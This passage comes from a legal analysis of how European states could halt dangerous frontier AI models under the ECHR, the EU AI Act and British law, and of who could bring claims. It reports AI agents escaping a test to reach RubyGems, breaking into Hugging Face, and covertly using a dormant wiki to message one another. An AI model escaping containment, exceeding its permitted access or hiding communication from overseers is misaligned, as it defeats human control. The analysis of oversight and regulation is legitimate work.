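The professors also describe a weaker reading of precaution, which permits restrictions without requiring them. The EU's courts have upheld protective measures against risks that scientists had not yet established. A government that suspended a model on incomplete evidence could cite those cases to defend itself against the developer, but a claimant could not use them to force the government to act.

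*Kotilainen* offers better support for a duty to act against one source of danger before a risk is immediate. The Court did not require a known victim, but the Finnish police had specific grounds for doubting one student's fitness to own a gun, and taking the gun would have been a minor step. Suspending a model that hundreds of millions of people use is far more serious. A claimant would need comparable grounds for doubting that model, such as a test showing that its safeguards had failed, and would probably have to ask for a temporary measure.

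Precaution can therefore lead to a halt, but only through regulation. Suppose a state follows the professors' advice and requires a licence for every frontier model. Two companies apply, and one model passes an independent test of its safeguards while the other fails. If the state licenses both, it has ignored its own evidence about the model that failed, and a court could find a breach of the framework duty without deciding when an attack would happen.

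In such a licensing system, if a developer told the regulator that the developer's safeguards no longer worked, the regulator might have to suspend the licence immediately while it investigated. Neither Christiano's forecast nor Türk's speech could lead to a suspension, because each would apply equally to the model that had passed.

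## What a European government could do

Under *Osman*, a state breaches the operational duty only if it fails to take a reasonable step within its powers. In the European Union, the European Commission has the strongest powers over frontier models, but the duty falls on the member states because the EU is not a party to the Convention. Britain's AI Security Institute has helped to test several leading models, but Parliament is not known to have passed a law designed to stop one.

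### Powers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which include frontier models. A model normally falls into this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text as the EU amended it in July.

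Under Article 55, these developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but to national authorities only "as appropriate". An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights, so near misses do not count. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A health ministry might therefore learn of a death more than ten days after the developer did, or not at all.

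Article 90 lets a scientific panel of outside experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level. This is the closest the Act comes to the specificity that *Osman* requires, although the risk need not be immediate. Before the AI Office uses its powers in response, it must inform the AI Board, where every member state has a representative. Governments would then struggle to claim that they had not been told about the suspected risk.

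The AI Office can also test a model itself when a developer's answers are insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult the Board, and may then appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also ask the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Oddly, only the milder request depends on an evaluation, while a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". But EU law requires proportionality, so the Commission would still need good evidence for a recall.

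In MLex (2026), Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, says that the AI Office cannot restrict models and that its powers go no further than fines. Article 93 plainly says otherwise. But Scannell has a point about enforcement, because Commission officials cannot switch off a model themselves. They have to ask the developer, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it refuses. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would be over €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

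Articles 90 to 93 concern models. Since July the AI Office has also had powers over products, such as ChatGPT, that are made by the same company as their model. It can inspect premises, make a company's promises binding and impose repeated penalty payments until the company complies. It also has the powers of a national product-safety authority, which include getting internet companies to block a website when nothing else would remove a serious risk.

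### How fast the Commission could move

Christoph describes the powers as a sequence from information to evaluation to measures. The Act allows, but does not require, the Commission to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the later steps. The developer normally has at least ten working days to give its views before a decision. The Commission can postpone hearing those views if a danger to health or safety is too urgent to wait.

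Suppose the AI Office gives a developer five days to answer questions, tests the model for ten days and allows two weeks for the hearing. The request to restrict the model would arrive after

5 + 10 + 14 = 29 days.

The US government imposed and lifted its controls on Fable 5 in 18 days. Even without the prior hearing, the Commission would need 15 days, which is too long if a dangerous model is a week from release. The Commission could act faster if a government institute had already tested the model, because Article 93 does not expressly stop it from relying on someone else's results when it asks for a restriction.

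Officials are likely to act more slowly than the law allows. The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

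### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. More than 30 companies received a request.

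The next test concerned a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI's agents had occupied it for two months, writing about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported "without undue delay". It is also unclear which reporting duty applied, since the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm.

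In another incident, in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI did not report it. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) states that the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report. A government that relied only on incident reports would have missed this incident.

On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, was asked what the EU could do about OpenAI's agents and replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), who quotes the remark from the news agency AFP in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, regards it as the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned recall in connection with specific incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

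OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's break-ins, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, but there is no public sign that it has issued an alert. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January.

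The Commission had spent more than four months on the Hugging Face break-in without announcing a formal investigation. That pace is reasonable for deciding whether to fine a company over a past breach, but would be far too slow if a model were endangering patients.

Older models raise a separate problem. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models marketed before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. These models include GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and which plaintiffs in one of the American lawsuits blame for a death.

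### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes a test

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that have not reached the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but legislators did not say what happens when a model breaks out of a closed test and attacks real computers.

The Commission's position is that Article 55 can apply to a model before its release. It told MLex that a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. A developer can argue that Article 55 never applied to an unreleased research model, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, because the model was never on the market. This is a natural reading of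 a law about products. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks the Commission's case-by-case approach does not give enough legal certainty.

The Commission's reading is fairly strong for a model that the developer also supplies to customers, because Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its use. That would help the Commission against Anthropic, which supplied Mythos 5 to outside partners. The reading is weaker for a model that nobody outside the company was ever meant to use. The Commission could then argue that a closed test becomes a real-world one when the model breaks into a real platform, but the legislators probably had planned trials in mind when they wrote the exception for real-world testing.

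Even if the Commission wins the argument, a recall would do little about an escaped research model, because no customers have it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that companies can say they have shut down one model and are using another. He suggests cutting off internet access until the developer solves the safety problem.

If the EU's courts rule for the developers, a member state could say that neither it nor the Commission had power under the Act to stop such tests. The Article 2 complaint would then concern the framework duty and European governments' knowledge of this gap from the summer of 2026.

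### What is left for a member state

Since July the AI Office has had exclusive responsibility under the Act for products such as ChatGPT. A national authority that suspects a breach can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request but has up to four months to say whether it will act. A state that knew of a real and immediate risk could not defend itself by saying it was waiting for a reply, at least if it could have done something else in the meantime.

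As an exception to the AI Office's exclusive role, national authorities still supervise AI systems in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and AI systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water. These are some of the systems most likely to kill someone if they fail. The AI Act's main rules for them do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, but medical-device law already lets a national authority take a dangerous device off the market.

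A state can also ask developers of general-purpose models for documentation of their testing and evaluation results, which they must keep and provide to national authorities on request. A ministry with good reason to worry about a model therefore could not easily say that only the company knew the results.

Other national powers come from outside the AI Act. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Under EU data protection law, a national authority can take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, even when another country's regulator normally leads. These measures must protect personal data, so they could suit a chatbot that mishandles teenagers' conversations but not a model whose only risk comes from the information it can provide about viruses.

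National security also remains each member state's responsibility under the EU treaties, and the AI Act does not change that. If the intelligence services learned that a group was about to use a model in an attack, a government could act under its security laws. The Court of Justice of the European Union does not let governments avoid EU law merely by invoking national security, so relying on security laws is legally much safer for a known plot than for a general concern about a model.

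### Who answers in Strasbourg

Because the EU has not joined the Convention, nobody can bring a case in Strasbourg against the Commission for failing to recall a model. It is less clear when a member state can be held responsible instead.

In *Matthews v. the United Kingdom* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that states may transfer powers to the EU but remain responsible for securing Convention rights. The Court relaxed this rule in *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), where Ireland had impounded an aircraft because an EU regulation required it to. The Court presumed that a state which does no more than EU law requires has complied with the Convention. An applicant can rebut this presumption by showing that the protection of rights was manifestly deficient.

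The presumption does not cover choices that EU law leaves to states. In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), Belgium had returned an asylum seeker to Greece under EU rules, and the Court held Belgium fully responsible because those rules also allowed it to examine the claim itself. In *Connolly v. 15 Member States* (2008), by contrast, a former Commission official complained about a dispute that only EU bodies had handled, and the Court rejected the complaint because no state had taken part.

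A decision by the Commission alone not to recall a model looks most like *Connolly*, so a claim against Portugal or Poland over that decision would probably fail. A claim about Portugal's own failure to act looks more like *M.S.S.* Portugal could have asked the AI Office to act, requested the documentation, warned hospitals or used its security laws, and EU law did not forbid any of these steps. The Court has not applied this case law to a state's failure to protect people from an AI system, and the cases mostly concern states' actions rather than their failures to act.

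This division could leave a gap in protection. If recalling a model were the only step that would save lives, the power to do so would lie with the Commission, which the Strasbourg Court cannot judge. A claimant might rely on *Matthews* to argue that the states gave away a power they needed without ensuring that the Commission would use it in time. That argument would be difficult, because the Commission is bound by the right to life in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the Strasbourg Court has generally regarded EU protection as equivalent to its own.

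### What Britain could do

The AI Act does not bind the United Kingdom. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but as of early December 2026 no Act is known to give a minister or regulator a general power to suspend a model because it is dangerous. The AI Security Institute tests models but has no statutory power to stop their release.

Several other laws could help in particular cases. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers or app stores to block a service that breaches its duties. The Act covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web, but it deals with harmful content, not a model's hacking skills. Export controls, which the US government used against Anthropic, could stop a British company from sending a model's weights abroad but would not keep an American model out of Britain.

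The broadest power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations when an event threatening serious damage to human welfare has occurred or "is about to occur". Ministers can use it only if the need is urgent and existing laws are not enough. The regulations can prohibit specified activities, but they lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

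The Act's conditions overlap with the Osman test. If an attack that could kill thousands were imminent, the operational duty would probably arise at about the same time as the emergency power, so ministers could not easily say they had no power to act. But like Anthropic's draft bill, the Act might not cover a danger to ten patients on ventilators, since that may not count as serious damage to the welfare of a region.

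Britain could therefore be the first European state to know that a model is dangerous but have no ordinary legal power to stop it. As its own institute learns more about such dangers, the government will find it harder to explain under the framework duty why ministers still lack that power.

### Six measures from light to heavy

A government should choose the least restrictive measure likely to avert the danger in time. It does not have to try milder ones first.

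| Measure | Where it works best | Main cost | Who can take it in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Almost any credible warning | Staff time, trade secrets | AI Office, partly national authorities |
| Warn the public | Dangers people can avoid | False alarms, tips for attackers | Any government |
| Protect likely targets | Attacks on known systems | Money and skilled staff | Any government |
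| Restrict access | One dangerous ability or group of users | Some customers lose useful functions | Mainly the Commission |
| Suspend | A grave danger that needs time to assess | Every user loses the service | Mainly the Commission |
| Recall | A lasting fault with no repair | Customers must replace the model | Mainly the Commission |

Demanding information takes so little effort that a state could rarely justify not doing it. But it doesn't protect anyone by itself, and a government that only asks questions while the danger continues would repeat Italy's mistake in Campania.

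A public warning helps when people can act on it. Parents can watch a teenager's use of a chatbot more closely, but a warning would not help people avoid an engineered epidemic. A public warning about a jailbreak could also show attackers what to try, so a government should tell any hospitals at risk first and publish the details after they have repaired their systems.

Protecting likely targets is the most useful measure against cyberattacks, because it works whichever model the attacker uses, including one whose weights are public. Every state can also do this itself. EU cybersecurity law already covers hospitals, energy and transport. But a government cannot immediately protect every hospital equally well, and the measure does not help a person whom a chatbot is encouraging to commit suicide.

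Restricting access could mean blocking certain requests, excluding children, cutting an agent's internet connection or limiting a model to approved customers. The developer can usually make these changes within days. Restrictions suit faults that testers can describe precisely, and they burden the company and its users much less than a shutdown.

A suspension makes sense when nobody yet knows how far a danger extends. Article 93 does not mention suspension, but the Commission could request a restriction for a limited time. The main difficulty is deciding when to end it, so the government should say in advance which test the repaired model has to pass. The US government apparently failed to do this with Fable 5.

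A recall goes further than a withdrawal because it also reaches copies that customers already have. A recall is hard to justify for a model on the developer's own servers, since a suspension protects people just as well and the developer can reverse it. For a model that customers run themselves, a recall may be the only order that addresses the danger, but the government would have to find all the copies.

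### When hospitals and defenders need the model

A halt would also take the model away from defenders, as the US order in June did, and from any hospital using it to sort urgent referrals. The Council of the EU acknowledges that companies develop frontier capabilities mainly outside Europe, so European defenders may have no local substitute.

Take some invented figures. A country has 400 hospitals that run the same faulty software, and on each day attackers break into one in every thousand of those still unrepaired, or 0.4 hospitals a day. With the model's help, staff repair the fault everywhere after five days. Without it they need 15. Removing the attackers' access to the model would cut the number of break-ins per day by 30%, to 0.28. The expected number of break-ins is then

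- 0.4 × 5 = 2 if everyone keeps the model
- 0.28 × 15 = 4.2 if nobody has it
- 0.28 × 5 = 1.4 if only the defenders keep it

Shutting the model down completely would more than double the number of break-ins, while restricting it to defenders would reduce that number. The result would change if attackers gained much more from the model, or if defenders had another one that was nearly as good. A government should therefore ask hospitals and security teams what they would lose before it requests a halt. This consultation should take hours rather than weeks.

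The European Commission plans to work with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on a blueprint for giving defenders structured access to advanced models. The blueprint would make it safer for a government to restrict a model, because officials would already know which organisations should keep access.

### Models on foreign servers

Most frontier models run on American companies' computers, often outside Europe. The AI Act requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU before it markets a model there, so officials have someone to contact. Officials can also threaten the company's European revenue, although they cannot enter a data centre in the United States.

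OpenAI's block in Italy shows that a company can close a service in one country. Determined users can get round the block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be somewhere else, and an attacker in another part of the world does not need to. Suppose that one in ten of the people who might use a model to attack European hospitals lives in the EU, and that half of those would get round a block. An EU-wide halt would then stop

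0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05,

or one attacker in twenty. European defenders would lose the model, while 95% of the attackers kept it.

A national block is a much better remedy for a chatbot that harms its own users, the kind of danger the Raine family alleges, than for hacking or biological weapons. In Italy, for example, a block would protect nearly all vulnerable teenagers who do not look for a way round it, because most of them use the chatbot from within the country. Against hacking or biological weapons, a European government would need the developer to change the model everywhere, or the US government to make it do so.

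A European government would have even less control over an agent that escapes during training in California. A court could not expect the government to stop the training, but it could expect the government to know, before an emergency begins, whom to call at each major developer.

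## Who could bring a claim

Article 34 of the Convention lets only the victims of a breach complain to the European Court of Human Rights, so a government could ignore a clear warning about an AI model and never have to defend that decision there. After a death, close relatives can usually bring the case. Before any harm occurs, claimants have to show that they are personally in danger, which is difficult when everyone faces the same danger.

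### Claims after a death

The Court treats close relatives of someone who has died as indirect victims. Ahmet Osman and his mother brought the *Osman* case, and Maşallah Öneryıldız complained about the deaths of nine relatives.

A complaint to the European Court of Human Rights is always against a state, so parents who blame a chatbot for their child's suicide would have to sue the company elsewhere. They could also bring a claim against the state, but they would have to prove that it breached its operational or framework duty. In *Rabone*, the parents had already settled a negligence claim against the hospital trust, but the UK Supreme Court still let them claim under Article 2 because the settlement had not compensated them for their own bereavement.

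Relatives can also complain that the state did not properly investigate the death. The duty to investigate is separate from the duty to prevent the death, so a state can breach it even if nobody could have foreseen the death. Investigators must be independent, act promptly and do enough to establish what happened and who was responsible. If negligence caused the death, a civil claim may be enough to satisfy this duty. But under *Öneryıldız*, the state must open a criminal investigation if officials knew of a lethal danger and disregarded it.

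After a death linked to AI, investigators would need the conversations or agent records, the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active at the time. They would have to act quickly to ask the developer to preserve all of this, because nobody can repeat a conversation with a model once the company has deleted that model. If the records were in California, a European state could only request them from the company or ask the US authorities for help. A court could blame the state for never asking, though not for being refused.

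An investigation into one death can help later claimants. In *A matter of life and breath for Ella*, Pearson (2025) examines the case of Ella Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old Londoner with asthma who died in 2013. She became the first person in Britain whose recorded cause of death included air pollution. After the inquest ended in December 2020, the coroner warned three government departments that delay in reducing pollution was causing avoidable deaths. Her mother and the government settled her claim in 2024, so no court decided whether Britain had breached Article 2. Pearson argues that, because of the coroner's warning, the state still cannot deny that it knows of a continuing threat.

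A coroner who found that a chatbot had contributed to a teenager's death could send ministers a similar warning. Because the coroner would have heard the evidence, the warning would be much stronger proof that the state knew of the risk than many lawsuits whose claims had not been tested in court.

### Claims before any harm

The European Court of Human Rights set out the general rules on victim status in its climate judgment, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024). The Court normally rules only on breaches that have already happened. Someone who fears a future breach can complain only in highly exceptional circumstances, and must produce "reasonable and convincing evidence" that the breach is likely to affect them personally.

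People whose lives are already in danger are in a better position, because a state that fails to protect them is in breach even if nobody has hurt them yet. In *R.R. and Others v. Hungary* (2012), for example, the applicants complained that the authorities had excluded them from a witness protection programme. In its guide, the registry of the European Court of Human Rights contrasts this case with that of Selahattin Demirtaş, a Turkish politician who failed to persuade the Court that a newspaper article had put his life at serious risk.

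A claimant who objects to a model already on sale can therefore try to show a present danger. If a developer plans to release a model next week, a claimant who objects to it is complaining about a future danger and probably has to meet the exceptional test.

The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a claim that anyone may bring in the public interest. The judges in the climate case worried that if almost anyone could claim to be a victim, people would use the courts to change general policies that elected governments should decide. In some earlier cases, the Court let members of an affected class complain about a law that applied to all of them. It refused to do this for climate change because the class would include "virtually anybody". The class would be just as broad for a complaint that AI endangers humanity.

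General fear does not make someone a victim either. In the European Court of Human Rights' *De Conto v. Italy and 32 Others* (2025), a young Italian woman complained that climate change caused her severe anxiety. A violent storm had hit her town in 2018, causing landslides and floods. Three judges unanimously rejected the complaint because her medical reports did not mention severe anxiety and nothing showed that the storm had endangered her life. On the same day, they rejected a similar complaint from Daniela Uricchio, who had sent no medical records. Someone frightened by Christiano's forecast of an AI takeover would also fail, even with an excellent medical report, because the report would prove only the fear and Article 2 requires a danger to life.

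### Standing in the climate and pollution cases

Four women complained as individuals in the climate case, alongside their association. The European Court of Human Rights held that each had to show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection, a threshold it called "especially high". The women had described how heatwaves affected their health, and the evidence showed that older women were particularly vulnerable. But the Court required proof about each applicant rather than about older women as a group. None had a critical condition that ordinary precautions could not relieve, so all four individual complaints failed.

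Their association, which had more than 2,000 members with an average age of 73, succeeded. To represent people affected by climate change, an association must exist lawfully in the country or have the right to act there. Its purpose must be to defend those people's human rights, and it must be genuinely qualified and representative. It does not have to show that any of its members would qualify as a victim alone. Sefkow-Werner (2025) points out in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* that the Court set a high threshold for individuals but mostly formal criteria for the association.

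Less than ten months later, the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear five associations in *Cannavacciuolo*, the case about toxic waste in Campania. They had campaigned against the dumping for years, and their founders and members lived in the affected municipalities. The judges acknowledged the associations' role as public watchdogs but held that only human beings have a right to life. The members could have complained themselves, as other residents did, and nobody suggested that they were too vulnerable to do so. According to Strasbourg Observers, the Court saw only the victims' extreme vulnerability and the special features of climate change as grounds for letting an association represent others without their authority.

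Unlike the Swiss women, individual residents of the listed municipalities did not have to show an especially pressing need for individual protection. The Court accepted their long residence in a polluted area as enough exposure. The pollution case is therefore the more helpful precedent for someone bringing a claim about an AI system, provided that something as clear as the official list separates the people in danger from everyone else. But the precedent may be fragile. *Giustizia ambientale, diritto alla vita e responsabilità dello Stato* (Bernasconi, 2025) states that a later judgment has already significantly limited what was new in the pollution case's approach to Article 2.

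### Whether the climate exception could extend to AI

A campaign group worried about AI would want the Court to treat it like the Swiss association, and several of the reasons for the climate exception seem to apply. A case about a frontier model would be technically complex and too expensive for most individuals. The harm might be irreversible, and the main complaint would often be that the state lacked adequate laws. In the climate judgment, the Court also warned that if it defined victims too narrowly, nobody could challenge even obvious failures by a government. That could happen with a danger that threatened everyone equally.

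The other reasons fit AI less well. The Court relied on the need to share burdens between generations, because the people whom climate change will harm most are young or not yet born and have little political influence. An attack carried out with an AI model's help would mainly kill people who are alive now and can bring their own claims. Human extinction would deprive future generations of life, but a claimant would first have to prove that a particular state's failure made extinction likely. The Court could also draw on a treaty that calls climate change "a common concern of humankind" and on the Aarhus Convention, which gives environmental groups access to justice. No comparable treaty gives associations the right to sue over AI.

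Frontier AI also lacks a body of research like the one that existed for climate change. When the Court allowed associations to bring climate claims, scientists had already linked tens of thousands of deaths in Europe to heatwaves.

After *Cannavacciuolo*, an ordinary chamber of seven judges would almost certainly refuse to extend the exception. The Grand Chamber could extend it, and would have the best reason to if a danger were well documented but too widespread for any individual to qualify. The association would still have to prove an imminent danger under Article 2, which the Swiss association did not need to do because it won under Article 8.

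### Four possible claimants

**Patients in a hospital under attack.** If an AI agent has entered a hospital's network, patients on the wards would have a very good claim, because the intrusion threatens them far more than it threatens the general public. Patients who have gone home unharmed or are due for surgery there next month would have a weaker claim.

A relative or guardian could normally act for an unconscious patient. In *Centre for Legal Resources on behalf of Valentin Câmpeanu v. Romania* (2014), the Court even let an association complain for a young man with severe mental disabilities who had died in a psychiatric hospital without known relatives or a guardian. An association might therefore be able to act for an unconscious patient who had nobody else.

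**Residents of a threatened city.** Suppose that the intelligence services learn that a group is using an AI model to plan an attack on the water supply of a city of 500,000 people. They estimate a 20% chance of an attack within a month, which would kill 5,000 residents. Each resident's risk of dying is

0.20 × 5,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.002,

or 1 in 500. The size of the city should not defeat the claim, since Campania's listed municipalities had almost six times as many inhabitants. If the group might instead choose any of ten similar cities, the risk falls to 1 in 5,000, and residents would find it harder to show that the danger is personal to them.

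An official decision that names the city would greatly help its residents' claims, because the Court deferred to the Italian government's list. The same deference could hurt the claims of people just outside the city boundary, even if they drank the same water. Secrecy may be the hardest problem in practice, because residents cannot complain about a threat that the government has not told them about, and they may learn of it only after an attack.

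**A named target of a user.** A man tells a chatbot that he intends to kill his former partner and asks for help finding her new address. If the chatbot's company informs the police, her claim to protection is an ordinary *Osman* claim, and she is easier to identify than any other claimant considered here. The threat must still be current. In *Tagiyeva v. Azerbaijan* (2022), an unknown attacker stabbed a well-known writer to death several years after a fatwa against him, and the Court found that the authorities had no duty to take special protective measures.

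She would be entitled to police protection from the man, such as his arrest or a safe place to stay, but probably not to have the chatbot withdrawn. To demand changes to the chatbot, she would need evidence that it kept helping him, or that he could easily return under another account. If the company never told anyone, she might not know that she had a claim.

A claim by **an association acting for the whole population** would fail under present case law, regardless of the association's size or the strength of its evidence. The association could still find and support an individual who qualified, or ask to submit arguments in someone else's case, as the environmental law charity ClientEarth did in *Cannavacciuolo*.

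An association might do better outside human rights law. Pearson describes how ClientEarth successfully challenged the British government over air pollution by relying on binding limits in EU law. If a country required a licence for each frontier model, an association might ask a court to enforce the licensing law without proving that anyone was a victim. The California nonprofits took a similar approach when they sued under business law.

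### When the developer is abroad

Nobody can sue the United States in the European Court of Human Rights. A claimant against a European state must come within that state's jurisdiction under Article 1 of the Convention, which normally means being on its territory.

Six young people from Portugal tried to widen this rule at the European Court of Human Rights in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). They argued that other countries controlled their "Convention interests" because those countries' emissions harmed them in Portugal. The Grand Chamber disagreed. A state can have jurisdiction abroad if it controls an area, as an occupying army does, or if its agents control a person, for example by holding them in custody. It does not gain jurisdiction merely because it could take a decision that affects someone in another country. The judges feared that otherwise states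 would owe duties to people practically anywhere in the world. The applicants' EU citizenship did not establish jurisdiction either.

The rule against relying on a state's ability to act would also defeat an argument that AI differs from greenhouse gases. The Court noted that greenhouse gases come from basic activities everywhere, and a claimant could reply that a frontier model comes from one company, whose government may be able to stop the release. Patients in France could complain about France if a French company's model endangered them, but patients in Germany would have to complain about Germany.

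The case would be harder if a government's own testing institute caused the harm. Suppose an AI agent run by Britain's AI Security Institute hacked a French hospital and a patient died. The Court has found jurisdiction where state agents beat or shot people abroad, but those agents were physically close to their victims. Britain could argue that nobody acting for it was near the patient. France could hardly be held responsible for a British test it knew nothing about, so if the Court found that Britain had no jurisdiction, the family would have no realistic claim against either state. That is a good reason for the Court to extend its case law to attacks that a state itself launches, but it has not yet done so.

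There is also a narrow exception for investigations. If Spanish prosecutors open their own criminal investigation into a death in Canada, this may be enough for the relatives to complain about the quality of that investigation.

In most cases, a claimant can realistically bring a claim only against their own state. Under *Duarte Agostinho*, that state must answer for its share of responsibility even if another country did more to cause the danger. But the claim can cover only steps that were within the state's powers.

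### National courts first

Applicants must use the effective remedies in their own country before they go to Strasbourg. They must raise the substance of their complaint there, meet national deadlines, and then apply to the Court within four months of the final decision. The young Portuguese applicants went straight to Strasbourg, so they lost against Portugal as well. Cornerstone Barristers' *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal* (2024) describes this as an orthodox application of the rule to a climate case. A claim about AI is unlikely to get more lenient treatment.

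A remedy must be able to address the complaint. In *Cannavacciuolo*, Italy argued that residents should have sued the polluters or the authorities for damages. The applicants replied that they wanted the state to clean up the land, and that damages would not achieve this. The Court went on to decide their case. A patient endangered by an AI agent could similarly argue that compensation after a death is no substitute for an urgent order to protect the ward.

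National courts can also act faster. A national judge can hear an urgent case within hours, while De Conto waited more than four years for a decision that her complaint was inadmissible, and the Campania residents waited about ten years for a judgment. Most AI models would be long out of use by then.

In Britain, the claim would come under the Human Rights Act 1998, which requires public authorities to respect Convention rights. This duty covers ministers, the police, public hospitals and the AI Security Institute, but it covers a private developer only if the developer performs a public function. Only someone the European Court of Human Rights would recognise as a victim can sue, normally within a year. A court can award damages or order an authority to act.

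Under the Act, an authority does not act unlawfully by failing to propose legislation to Parliament. A patient could ask a British judge to order better protection for a hospital, but could not win a claim that ministers should have introduced a law on frontier models. That complaint about the framework duty might have to go to the Strasbourg Court. British judges can declare an existing Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, but this does not change the law, and the Strasbourg Court has generally not required applicants to seek such a declaration first.

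In the EU, a national court could order its government to use its powers but not order the European Commission to recall a model. The EU's courts can rule that the Commission has unlawfully failed to act, but a private claimant must usually show direct and individual concern. In *Carvalho and Others v Parliament and Council* (2021), they dismissed a case that families had brought against the EU's climate targets, because climate change did not affect those families in a way that distinguished them from everyone else. A challenge to the Commission's handling of a model with millions of users would probably face the same objection.

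### What an interim measure could order

Under Rule 39, the European Court of Human Rights can order a state to take or avoid a particular step while a case is pending, but only if there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm to a Convention right. According to the Court's *Applying for interim measures*, it uses this power only in exceptional cases, most of which involve a clearly arguable threat to "life and limb".

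The Court's practice direction, *Requests for interim measures*, lets a party or "any other person concerned" request them. An association might therefore be able to alert the judges to a danger, but the underlying case would still need a victim. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Interim measures at the European Court of Human Rights*, applicants must first use any national remedy that would suspend the threatened action. A patient would normally have to ask a national judge for an urgent order before applying to Strasbourg.

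Rule 39 does not define what a measure may contain. The simplest measure is an order to a government not to deport someone to a country where they might be killed. An AI case would usually require the state to do something about a third party, which is harder to put into an order. The Court also has no power over OpenAI or the European Commission, so it could not switch off a model itself.

The court could realistically order the government to take all available steps to protect the hospital patients and to report quickly on what it had done. If officials had refused even to contact the developer, the judges might go further and require the government to try to have the agent's run stopped.

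Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so a claimant could ask the European Court of Human Rights for an interim measure if a state was about to license the publication of dangerous weights. The British Institute of Human Rights' *Interim Measures of the European Court of Human Rights* describes the case of Natalie Evans, whose former partner did not want her to use their frozen embryos. An interim measure prevented the destruction of the embryos until the Court had decided her claim, which she lost. To justify a similar measure, the release of the weights would also have to create an imminent risk of irreparable harm to the claimant's own rights. A request on behalf of the general public would almost certainly fail, but patients might succeed if a known group was waiting to use the weights to attack their hospital.

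Since *Mamatkulov and Askarov v. Turkey* (2005), the Court has treated a state's failure to comply with an interim measure as a breach of the Convention. But the British Institute of Human Rights notes that these measures are not part of British domestic law. A claimant in Britain might therefore have an order from the Court and still need ministers to carry it out.

### The UN Covenant outside Europe

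The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life in most countries outside Europe, including the United States. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the Covenant, takes a wider view of jurisdiction than the Strasbourg Court. In General Comment No. 36, the Committee expects states to regulate companies on their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on lives abroad. On that reading, the United States would owe a duty to European hospital patients when it decides how to supervise OpenAI. The US government has long rejected such a broad reading.

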